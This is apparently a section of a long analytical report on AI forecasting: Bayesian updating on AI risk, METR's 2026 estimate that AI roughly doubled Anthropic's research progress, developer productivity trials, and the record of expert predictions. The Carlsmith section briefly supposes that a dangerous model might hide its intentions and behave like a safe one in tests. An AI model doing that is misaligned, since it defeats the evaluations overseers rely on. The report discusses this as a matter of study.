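The people who measure AI progress and the people who fear it also know each other well. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR's office is in a shared building in Berkeley, one floor below Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. METR takes no money from AI companies but accepts free computing credits from them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR and Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member,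 two of the most alarmed people it quotes, are married. It also reports that a co-author of METR's study of Anthropic received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR disclosed this, and its rules would now require the person to withdraw from the work.

Social and professional ties within a group don't show that anyone is biased, but they make the group's agreement weaker evidence that its view is right. Suppose 1,000 people read an argument for an intelligence explosion, and the 50 who find it convincing take jobs at research institutes devoted to the subject. A visitor to the institutes will find almost everyone convinced, even if the argument is bad. Members who later have doubts may also hesitate to share them, because their friends and employers belong to the same group.

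A shared vocabulary adds to this, because asking someone for their "timeline" assumes that the event is coming and that only the date is in doubt. The words can also hide disagreement. Zvi points out that some people use "timelines" for the time until AI can do all AI research, while others mean the time until everyone is dead. He quotes an OpenAI employee who noticed that "no longer in control" means human extinction to some people and a gradual loss of human influence to others.

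Fisher and Severini distinguish people who think a transformation by AI is likely from those who think it is inevitable. Vinge thought it was inevitable, because superintelligent machines would be so valuable that people would do anything to build them first. This belief can be self-fulfilling, since a company that expects its rivals to build such a machine has a reason to hurry, which gives its rivals a reason to hurry too. The belief is also convenient for people working on the technology, because it implies that they can't be blamed for something that would have happened anyway.

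### Arguments that can justify anything

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes a test for arguments of this kind in *Galaxy brain resistance* (2025). He asks how hard it would be to abuse a style of thinking to "argue for pretty much whatever you want", including something you had already decided on for other reasons. A style that is easy to abuse has low galaxy brain resistance.

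People can use the argument that "superintelligence is inevitable, so careful people should build it first" to justify what they already wanted to do, such as starting an AI company, taking a well-paid job at one, or skipping a safety test to stay ahead of someone less careful. Appeals to enormous stakes have the same weakness, because a person who already wanted a particular law can say that any sacrifice is justified to prevent extinction. Superintelligence may still be inevitable, and the stakes may still be enormous, but a person who reaches a convenient conclusion this way should look for a separate reason to believe it.

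People can protect a belief from evidence in a similar way. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone in 2018 who would accept evidence as a reason to worry but only pure argument as a reason for comfort. This is inconsistent with probability theory. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model would misbehave in a test 60 percent of the time and a safe one 20 percent. Misbehaviour then raises the probability of danger to 56 percent, and good behaviour must lower it to 18 percent. A dangerous model might instead hide its intentions and behave exactly like a safe one, but then neither good nor bad behaviour in the test would be evidence about the danger.

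Sceptics can also make their claims impossible to refute. Carlsmith mentions the habit of deciding that a task doesn't require real AI as soon as a machine can do it. For example, someone might say that computers can't reason because they can't solve a certain problem, and then, once a computer solves it, say that the problem never required reasoning.

### Reasons to dismiss the danger

Dismissing the danger can also be profitable. Lovely, in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the Slovenian version of an *MIT Technology Review* article, describes the response in Washington after GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's chief AI adviser, said the predictions of doom had been wrong. Sriram Krishnan, another technology investor in the White House, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved.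 Strict regulation would cost AI investors money, so people with that background have a reason to prefer this conclusion. Researchers who work on present harms, such as biased software, have a different reason, since they compete for public attention with those who warn of doom.

An interested party's opinion is weak evidence because they would probably give it whether or not it were true. Suppose an adviser with money in AI would call the danger imaginary 95 percent of the time if it were imaginary, and 85 percent of the time if it were real. His statement would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. The same reasoning applies to a campaigner who would warn of the danger whether or not it were real.

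The claim that earlier warnings failed deserves an answer, whatever the motives behind it. Scott Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* compares two theories about the war in Ukraine. The first gives each new type of weapon the West supplies a 2 percent chance of provoking Russia to use a nuclear weapon, and the second gives it no chance. If the theories start out equally likely, supplying three new types of weapon without a nuclear attack lowers the probability of the first theory only from 50 to 48.5 percent. If the first theory had put the chance at 50 percent each time, its probability would fall to 11 percent. Failed warnings therefore count heavily against people who were confident but very little against people who warned of a small chance. *AI 2027* set its most dramatic events in 2027, so a disappointing product in 2025 could make those events less likely but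 could not rule them out.

Naam shows how to disagree without discussing motives. He calls the staff of METR and the AI Futures Project smart and honest, and says they did their best when there was little data from real work. He then uses newer data to argue that their charts are wrong. Readers can check this argument without knowing anything about his character or investments.

### Carlsmith on predictable updating

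A rational person can sometimes predict which way their opinion will change, though people often think otherwise. Someone who is 99 percent sure who won an election should expect the newspaper to raise this to 100 percent. The 1 percent chance of a fall to zero balances the 99 percent chance of a small rise. Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities the person might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is.

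Carlsmith's example dates from 2023, when GPT-4 was new. Suppose someone is 80 percent sure that GPT-6 will be alarmingly clever. If it is, they expect to put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50 percent, and if it isn't, at 10 percent. Their probability today should be

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

Some people predict that GPT-6 will be frightening but put the risk at only 10 percent, because the model doesn't exist yet and the danger doesn't feel real. When it arrives, they will be frightened by something they had predicted and will raise their estimate, though they should have made most of that increase in advance.

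This also limits the chance that a probability will grow by a given factor. If today's probability is p, and there is a chance q that it will later be at least x times as large, then p must be at least q × x × p, so q is at most 1/x. A probability therefore has at most a 50 percent chance of doubling and a 10 percent chance of growing tenfold. A sceptic who gives catastrophe a 1 percent chance, but sees a one in five chance that the next models will raise their estimate to 10 percent, should already be at 2 percent or more. By the same limit, a pessimist who is 99.99 percent sure of doom must think there is at most a 1 percent chance that they will ever fall to 99 percent, because their probability of avoiding doom would have to grow a hundredfold.

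Carlsmith found this mistake in his own six-premise estimate. He had put the total risk at 5 percent and the chance that the relevant AI systems would exist by 2070 at 65 percent, which implied a risk of only about 8 percent if they did exist. He realised that he would be far more worried than that if such machines were in front of him.

Some steady increases in worry are reasonable. In another of his examples, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall ahead. Any waterfall has a 10 percent chance of being large enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8 percent. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. You will probably pass that point without seeing a sign, and your risk will then rise to 10 percent. If your estimate jumps to 50 percent instead, either you have learned something surprising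 about the waterfall or you never really believed the 8 percent.

A person also has to decide whether to trust their future fear. A nervous flyer who knows that a crash will seem much more likely once the plane takes off shouldn't raise their estimate beforehand. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self, who will have more information, but he calls this a judgement. A commenter on his essay adds that regular swings in an estimate are suspect even when the average is right. A rational person should give less than a 0.5 percent chance to their probability going from 20 to 30 percent and back ten times in a row.

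### Reactions to METR's November report

On 5 November 2026 METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for an AI that could take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. He wrote that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Kokotajlo described himself as "scared, sad, and angry". Mother Jones reported that most people even in this community still expected the extreme risks to be a few years away.

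In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi was surprised at how many people were surprised. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and staff at the leading companies had been saying publicly that progress was accelerating. He concluded that anyone who revised their views substantially in November had been making a mistake before then. In a later post, he worried that some people were now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He put the chance of a fully automated AI researcher that year somewhat below 50 percent.

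Carlsmith's limit can be used to check the first complaint. Suppose someone gave full automation in 2027 a 20 percent chance and was 70 percent sure that METR would report an acceleration. The report could then raise their estimate to at most 0.2/0.7, or about 29 percent. It could raise the estimate to 60 percent only if they had given such a report at most a one in three chance. Zvi says Kokotajlo had given only about 4 percent to the kind of acceleration that occurred, so his earlier estimates allowed a very large revision.

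I think the complaint is fair to people who already believed what the companies said, but too harsh on everyone else. AI companies have reasons to advertise their progress, so an outside group's estimate is better evidence, even though Anthropic redacted much of the basis for this one. METR's researchers hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either.

The charge of overreaction can also be tested. Mother Jones reports that later in November OpenAI published richer data on its own research, which showed only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. A forecaster who revised their forecast substantially after the first report should have moved back at least a little after the second, unless they had reason to think only Anthropic's experience mattered.

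### What researchers have measured

Many people say that AI frightens or exhausts them, but good measurements are scarce. *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, a 2024 survey of 300 people, reports fear of death in 96 percent of them and anxiety about meaninglessness in 93 percent, and connects both to AI. But 90 percent said yes when asked whether they often think about death and feel anxious as a result, a question that doesn't mention AI. An observational survey like this can't separate distress caused by AI from distress people would have had anyway.

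The remaining evidence is mostly anecdotal. Glyph, a programmer sceptical of generative AI, calls the constant discussion of it "relentless, inescapable, and exhausting" in *I Think I'm Done Thinking About genAI For Now*. Carlsmith had a nightmare about the launch of a new AI. Geoffrey Hinton has attributed his concern about existential risk to being "mildly depressed", according to Fisher and Severini. These accounts show that people on both sides feel the strain, but not how common it is.

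Researchers have better evidence on whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms, as a 2023 *Nature* editorial suggested it does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, who came from the United States and Britain according to DIZH, a digital research programme in Zurich. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones, and this concern stayed high even after they read the catastrophic headlines.

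*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes referred to existential risk as "sci-fi doom", so any bias she had was probably against this result. That makes the result more credible. However, the experiments measured only what people said after reading a few headlines, not how newspapers divide their space or governments their budgets, where one concern could still displace another.

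Fear also doesn't reliably lead to action. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found evidence that public concern rises more when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for campaign and policy groups, which need to know what persuades people but also have an interest in the answer. Calm behaviour is also hard to interpret. The Business Times observes that a person with no influence over AI may as well carry on as normal, so someone who goes to work and pays into a pension may be just as worried as someone who doesn't.

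### Practical safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to write down predictions before the evidence arrives. Before the next major report on AI progress, a forecaster can list the possible findings, the chance of each, and the forecast they would make after seeing it. Suppose they think there is a 70 percent chance that the report will show progress accelerating. If it does, they would put the chance of full automation within two years at 25 percent, and if it doesn't, at 10 percent. The weighted average is 20.5 percent, so if they have been telling people 12 percent, they should change that figure now. Writing down their reasons also makes it harder to claim afterwards that the result was obvious.

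Betting gives people a financial reason to forecast carefully, but nobody could collect the winnings from a bet on extinction. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem by paying Yudkowsky $100 in advance. Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still here on 1 January 2030. For Yudkowsky this is like a loan at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation. A person might accept such a loan without expecting the world to end, so the bet is weak evidence of the exact probability he assigns to extinction. Bets on earlier events, such as a model's score on a stated test by a stated date, are more informative and can be settled while both sides are alive.

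Taking time away from the subject is harder to justify with evidence, but a short break uses little of the time available. Even someone who thinks they have just one year would use only about 4 percent of it by waiting two weeks after an alarming report before making a major decision. Carlsmith cautions that making a catastrophe feel more vivid isn't always useful, and that staying motivated and avoiding depression is a separate skill from estimating the risk correctly.

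Some decisions do not require an exact date. Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it assumes the crucial events can't happen in 2027 or if it fails when they take longer. Suppose a charity has $12 million to spend on making AI safer. If it spends everything in 2027, it will have nothing left to spend in 2030. If it spreads the money evenly over ten years and 2027 turns out to be decisive, it will end that year with $10.8 million unspent. Spending half in 2027 and the rest over the next four years is tolerable in both futures, although it is not the best plan for either.

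## Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

An intelligence explosion requires AI systems to speed up AI research, and researchers can already check whether they do. "Speeding up" can mean that a programmer finishes a task sooner, a team runs more experiments in a month, or a company's models improve more in a year. The growth equations describe the last of these, which is the hardest to measure.

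Randomised trials give the clearest evidence of whether AI makes people faster. People are randomly assigned to work with or without AI on each task, so apart from luck, any difference in average time comes from the AI. But trials take months and usually cover tasks that take a few hours. A company's internal data cover its overall progress but have no comparison group, since nobody can observe the same company in the same year without AI. Staff surveys are quick and may be the only source of information about a model that a company finished last month, but people are poor judges of their own speed. Researchers can also give an AI system a complete research question and ask specialists to judge the result. This tests whether AI can replace researchers, but shows little about how much it helps them.

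### METR's trials with software developers

In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for years. Each listed real tasks, from fixing bugs to adding features, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* reports that tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI.

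The developers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent. Their tasks had actually taken 1.19 times as long as they would have without AI, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the study, told IBM that the trial could not explain this gap, and that time saved is only one aspect of productivity.

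The trial is now out of date, since it tested the tools of early 2025, and its participants knew their projects unusually well. The developers also chose which tasks to submit. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant also left out large, open-ended projects, on which AI might have helped more, and thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

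METR then ran a second trial with newer tools. Developers from the first trial now took about 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4 percent less, though neither result ruled out zero effect. METR did not trust these figures. Its main reason, quoted in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, was that many more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers now ran several AI agents at once, so it was unclear how much time they had spent on each task.

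Selection of this kind can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer's tasks are equally long, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves a quarter of the total time, but if the developer withholds every task on which it helps, the trial will show no saving. METR (2026) thinks the bias was probably limited, because only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, but it also thinks its estimate was likely a lower bound. It expects the problem to get worse as AI improves, because developers will be even less willing to work without it.

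### Merged code and automated work

AI companies' own figures show much larger effects. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code per day as in the years before 2025. The company calls the increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the metric measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

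Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, still concludes from this number that coding agents alone more than double what each researcher gets done, if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Colleagues at METR disagree with him. In a simple model of Kwa's reasoning, research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power a, where a is the share of research that consists of coding. If coding is half of research, eight times the code yields 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the research. If coding is a third, research output doubles.

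The weak point is the assumption about the value of a line of code. One reader of Kwa's note objected that faster coding lets a team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. Another supposed that coding takes half of a researcher's time and that nothing can substitute for the other half. A researcher who wrote only useful code could then at most double their output of it, even if coding became instant. An eightfold increase in code would therefore mean either that coding can replace some of the other work or that much of the new code is worth little. One of METR's *Notes*, from March, reports a related problem with AI-written code. Project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the recent agents' solutions that passed the automatic tests in a standard programming benchmark.

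The share of research that AI carries out also doesn't measure speed. If AI instantly did the 26 percent that Anthropic counted in August and everything else stayed the same, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because people also use AI for the other 74 percent, or smaller, if checking the AI's work takes time. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. That forecast is about who does the work, and progress could still depend on the last few tasks that AI can't do.

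Anthropic's risk reports give a more cautious picture than its coding figures. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic judged in its August report that AI made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. The company was less confident in this judgement than before, because its models were getting close to the top score on its most concrete tests. The models' scores still differed on one test, which measured whether a model could substitute for the company's researchers. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 54.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3 percent for the later Mythos 5 and 62.8 percent for an unreleased model called Model 2.

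METR (2026) had found that the equivalent part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR objected to a staff survey's small sample and framing, and to an argument that overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's investigation inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published the results on 5 November. Its researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, records of code and spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

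METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

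The estimated acceleration depends on which models the analysis includes. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the acceleration was earlier listed as 1.7 in the documentation for a released model, Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher because it adds newer models that the public cannot use. METR's other analyses of the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and its estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories.

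METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and its researchers guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. Progress was running at 1.9 times the old pace. Removing 80 percent of the 0.9 increase leaves a rate of about 1.18 without AI's extra contribution. By that guess, AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This is compatible with Anthropic's August judgement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research, although METR's data run about three months later.

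Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly speeds up research by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, so it was not confident in this finding.

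Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. Its researchers disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's analysis and its position under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Zvi reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra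 thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

### How twelvefold productivity fits a doubling

Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. It seems odd that the company's models are improving only twice as fast if its staff are 12 times as productive.

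Error probably explains part of the gap. The numbers come from informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, and METR called them very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and participants in the 2025 trial misjudged their own speed even after doing the tasks. But correcting for an error as large as theirs, a factor of 1.5, would only reduce 12 to 8.

People may also be reporting speed rather than value, which METR (2026) separates in a survey of AI users. Speed is how much less time a task takes, and value is how much more useful the results are to the person or team. Suppose a researcher used to spend an afternoon making one chart and can now make 12 in the same time. They are 12 times as fast at making charts, but if only the first two are worth looking at, the afternoon's work has at most doubled in value. AI also leads people to take on tasks they would not otherwise have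 thought worth doing, which inflates estimates of speed more than estimates of value.

Most researchers also do work that AI speeds up much less, such as deciding what to test and persuading colleagues to provide the chips. If AI makes half of a job 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job gets done only 1.8 times as fast.

Even a true twelvefold gain for every researcher would not make the company's progress 12 times as fast, because the number of chips has not risen in proportion. Suppose research effort depends equally on labour and computing power, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Twelve times the labour with the same computing power then multiplies effort by the square root of 12, or about 3.5. If the speed of progress rises only as the square root of effort, because people duplicate each other's work, progress becomes about 1.9 times as fast. These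 exponents are only illustrative, but a twelvefold gain per researcher and a much smaller gain in the company's progress can both be real.

The two numbers also cover different periods. The polls cover work done in October with the newest model. The AECI trend is averaged over a year, and staff used weaker models for most of it. The trend also can't yet include the models that October's research will improve. If the new tools are as useful as staff think, the measured acceleration should increase during 2027.

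Self-reports would be more informative if companies asked more exact questions. Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, explains that, taken literally, this would make the AI worth as much to the company as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour. Redwood said that if this were true, it would expect powerful AI radically sooner. Companies could ask managers whether they would exchange the AI for employees who worked four times as fast, which is harder to answer carelessly than "how many times more productive are you?"

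### Criticisms of the doubling

The AECI measures performance on tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and AI companies train their models heavily on such tasks. Kelvin Chan and Kaitlyn Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned the acceleration might be limited to these tasks. METR added that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, so it could err in either direction. This point would be more persuasive if outsiders had a measure of real-world effects to compare with the index.

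The baseline may also be too low, as METR acknowledges that Anthropic's early growth rate could have been unusually slow. When the first signs of acceleration appeared in the spring, Todd suggested that Anthropic had been behind on the public index and might have caught up. A company that copies its rivals' methods can improve faster for a while without the whole field accelerating. METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other laboratories, which gives this explanation some support. Todd also suggested that Anthropic might have made an unusually large one-off increase in training compute. METR's finding about compute is evidence against that as an explanation for the whole year, though outsiders cannot check the numbers.

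With few models, the estimated speedup depends heavily on where the faster trend is assumed to begin. Anthropic's estimates for Claude Mythos Preview are that progress became 1.86 times as fast if the trend begins with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it begins with Opus 4.6, released about two months before Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, was close to the old trend. Zvi accepts that the public models alone would fit a single jump with no lasting change in the rate, but he thinks the unreleased ones rule this out. The unreleased models do make the case for a lasting change much stronger, but no independent laboratory can test them.

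The guess of 80 percent is the weakest part of the assessment. METR could observe that progress sped up while Anthropic used more AI, but not how fast Anthropic would have progressed with less. It also thought that causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025, and the measured change begins in October 2025. If a new training method caused the first part of that change, and staff then used the better models more, progress and AI use would rise together even if AI had contributed little at the start. METR responds that AI's share grew over the year, and its interviews and surveys are consistent with AI doubling the pace. The strongest evidence for that response may be in the redacted pages.

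Readers therefore have to trust METR more than is ideal, as METR admits. Anthropic invited the investigation while preparing to sell shares, and evidence of rapid progress may attract investors. But METR's researchers had not expected this result, so they are less likely to have found an acceleration because they were looking for one. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another close observer, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

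Later assessments may be easier to check. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a separate arrangement from October that gives six METR employees office space and access to many internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public. But model architecture remains off limits, and AI companies still choose their own evaluators.

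### Evidence that points elsewhere

AI systems were much less impressive on whole research projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who wrote those papers rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

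Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and a paper's author may prefer their own answer. But the result agrees with what METR found at Anthropic, where AI mostly assisted people. An agent that does weeks of engineering in a few hours can greatly speed up a researcher who chooses the question and notices when an analysis makes no sense. Without that researcher, the agent may quickly produce a bad paper. AI can therefore speed up research substantially before it can do research alone, so the failures of autonomous agents are weak evidence against acceleration and better evidence that the loop doesn't yet run by itself.

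OpenAI's data also support a more modest view. In October its agents still failed at most research tasks that take a person a few hours, and its November data showed only a small increase in the pace of progress. Anthropic may be accelerating faster, the companies may be measuring different things, or METR's estimate may be too high. OpenAI treats its newest flagship as High for self-improvement, but that classification is about what a model can do, and a company could have such a model for months before it affected the rate at which models improve.

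Another approach is to look for discoveries. If AI had made research much faster, people should be finding more software vulnerabilities, mathematical results and better algorithms. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of such discoveries in a note of 14 August 2026, *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* This kind of evidence doesn't rely on people's sense of their own productivity, and it is much harder to redact, since anyone can count published results.

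But a sudden rise in recorded discoveries would not prove that research inside a laboratory had accelerated. The number of known vulnerabilities can rise because more people are searching, and AI makes it easier to publish minor results. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts would appear as a jump on a single day in October, regardless of when its model did the work. The records also leave out discoveries that companies keep secret, which are likely to include the training methods that matter most for self-improvement, so research could accelerate inside a laboratory while the public record stayed steady.

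Contests with a fixed goal are easier to interpret. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time. METR has sorted the improvements by whether people or AI agents contributed them. If agents found most of the improvements and the record also began to fall faster, that would be direct evidence that AI speeds up one small part of AI research. The contest provides little evidence about very large models, whose training runs are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times.

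### An explosion or a one-off speed-up

If the rate of progress doubles, it might then level off or keep rising, and these would lead to very different futures. AI assistants might have doubled the speed of research once, as a better programming language might, or each better model might make the next one arrive sooner still. The table supposes that Anthropic's index rose by 15 points a year before October 2025 and by 28.5 points in the following year. In the middle column, the pace jumped in October 2025 and has stayed constant since. In the last column, the pace has grown exponentially since then, by a factor of a little over three per year.

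| Six months ending | Points gained after a one-off speed-up | Points gained with continuing acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 14 | 10 |
| October 2026 | 14 | 18 |
| April 2027 | 14 | 33 |
| October 2027 | 14 | 59 |

Both paths give the same total for the year that METR studied, so its headline figure fits both. The scores within that year give some evidence about which path is right, and METR did see evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further. But over that year the paths differ by only a few points per half-year, which a single unusual model could hide. By April 2027 the difference should be easy to see, at least if models aren't yet close to the tests' maximum scores. Li and colleagues' results suggest that if progress comes in large steps instead, clear evidence could arrive too late to be useful.

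METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) suggests that a threefold increase in the pace of AI progress could be a sign that AI is having transformative effects on research. Anthropic's figure would have to rise by more than half to reach that level, but the top of METR's range is already there. Even a threefold increase could be a one-off gain, so what happens to the pace afterwards matters as much as the level.

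A more informative test would be whether progress keeps accelerating when only the quality of the models changes. A company can speed up its progress for a time by spending more on chips, hiring more people, or giving AI a larger share of the work. The first two aren't self-improvement, and the third ends once AI does all the work. If progress accelerates with each new model even after adjusting for these factors, better AI is producing better AI at an increasing rate. If progress slows whenever the other inputs stop growing, r is probably below 1.

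Another useful measure is the time between model generations. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. Finishing three models in about four months would show a shorter feedback loop only if each model had helped to build the next. They could equally be parallel projects that began months earlier. A company could resolve this by publishing the date on which each model started to contribute to its successor, without revealing its training methods.

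Developers increasingly refuse to join METR's experiment because they don't want to work without AI. Laboratories could also run a version that developers may accept more readily, in which everyone has AI but some use an older model. A company could randomly assign its newest model to half of its research projects for three months, give the others the previous model, and have reviewers who don't know the assignment judge the results. This would directly measure the effect of a better model on AI research. If the newest model made projects 20 percent more productive, and its successor later made them 30 percent more productive under the same rules, the feedback would be getting stronger. A fall from 20 percent to 10 would suggest that most of the gain had already come. Because teams share code and ideas, the measured difference would be too small, and a three-month project may not predict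 success in a large training run.

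## Expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and their record

Most published dates for superhuman AI come from asking people, usually AI researchers or forecasters with good records, when they expect it. The answers are useful only if people can forecast events decades away, and very few studies have checked whether they can.

### Forecasts over 25 years

In 1988 and 1997 Philip Tetlock asked specialists and generalists to estimate the chances that various countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. A companion piece, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, gives the scores as the chance that a forecaster rated a case where the event happened as more likely than a case where it didn't,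 so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

In 25-year forecasts of nuclear proliferation, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. The specialists' advantage grew with the length of the forecast. Borders were harder to forecast, with a score of 0.86 over five years, but no result fell below 0.75.

These scores are impressive, but *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* attributes them partly to easy questions. Borders rarely move, and few countries try to build a bomb. The score also measures only ranking. Someone who gave one country a 2 percent chance of building a bomb and every other country 1 percent would score perfectly if only the first one built it, even though 2 percent was a poor forecast. Ranking many countries is a different task from judging a single event like a singularity.

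In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser looked for other long-range forecasts to learn from and found most of them very hard to score. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, his review for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), lists vague wording among the main obstacles. One forecast, from 1975, was that a satellite system would relay data "at gigabit rates" by 2000, without specifying whether one brief test would count. Another, from 1980, was that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual total was 6.16 billion, so the forecast was only 3 percent too high. But it included no probability or margin of error, so nobody can tell whether its author was well calibrated.

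### Ninety-five dates for AI

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from the 1950s. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts, and the predictions current in 2012 resembled earlier ones that had already failed.

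Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether personal hopes bias predictions. Pattie Maes of MIT had noticed that colleagues who hoped to copy their minds into computers expected this to become possible around the time they turned seventy. Kevin Kelly, who wrote *Thinkism*, named the pattern the Maes-Garreau law. Armstrong and Sotala compared each predicted date with the predictor's life expectancy and found no sign of the pattern. The research group AI Impacts later corrected and re-analysed the data, and found almost no correlation between a predictor's age and the predicted wait (−0.017).

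This is good evidence against the crude version of the theory, in which older people pick earlier dates so that they can expect to live to see AI. It doesn't rule out wishful thinking, because a 35-year-old and a 55-year-old who both predict AI "in twenty years" can both hope to live to see it.

AI Impacts also qualified the comparison with failed predictions, finding that people predicted similar waits for AI before and after 2000, but that the six predictions from before 1980 were probably more optimistic than later ones. People who made public statements gave earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys, so a collection of public statements exaggerates how soon researchers in general expect AI.

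#### Kurzweil's score

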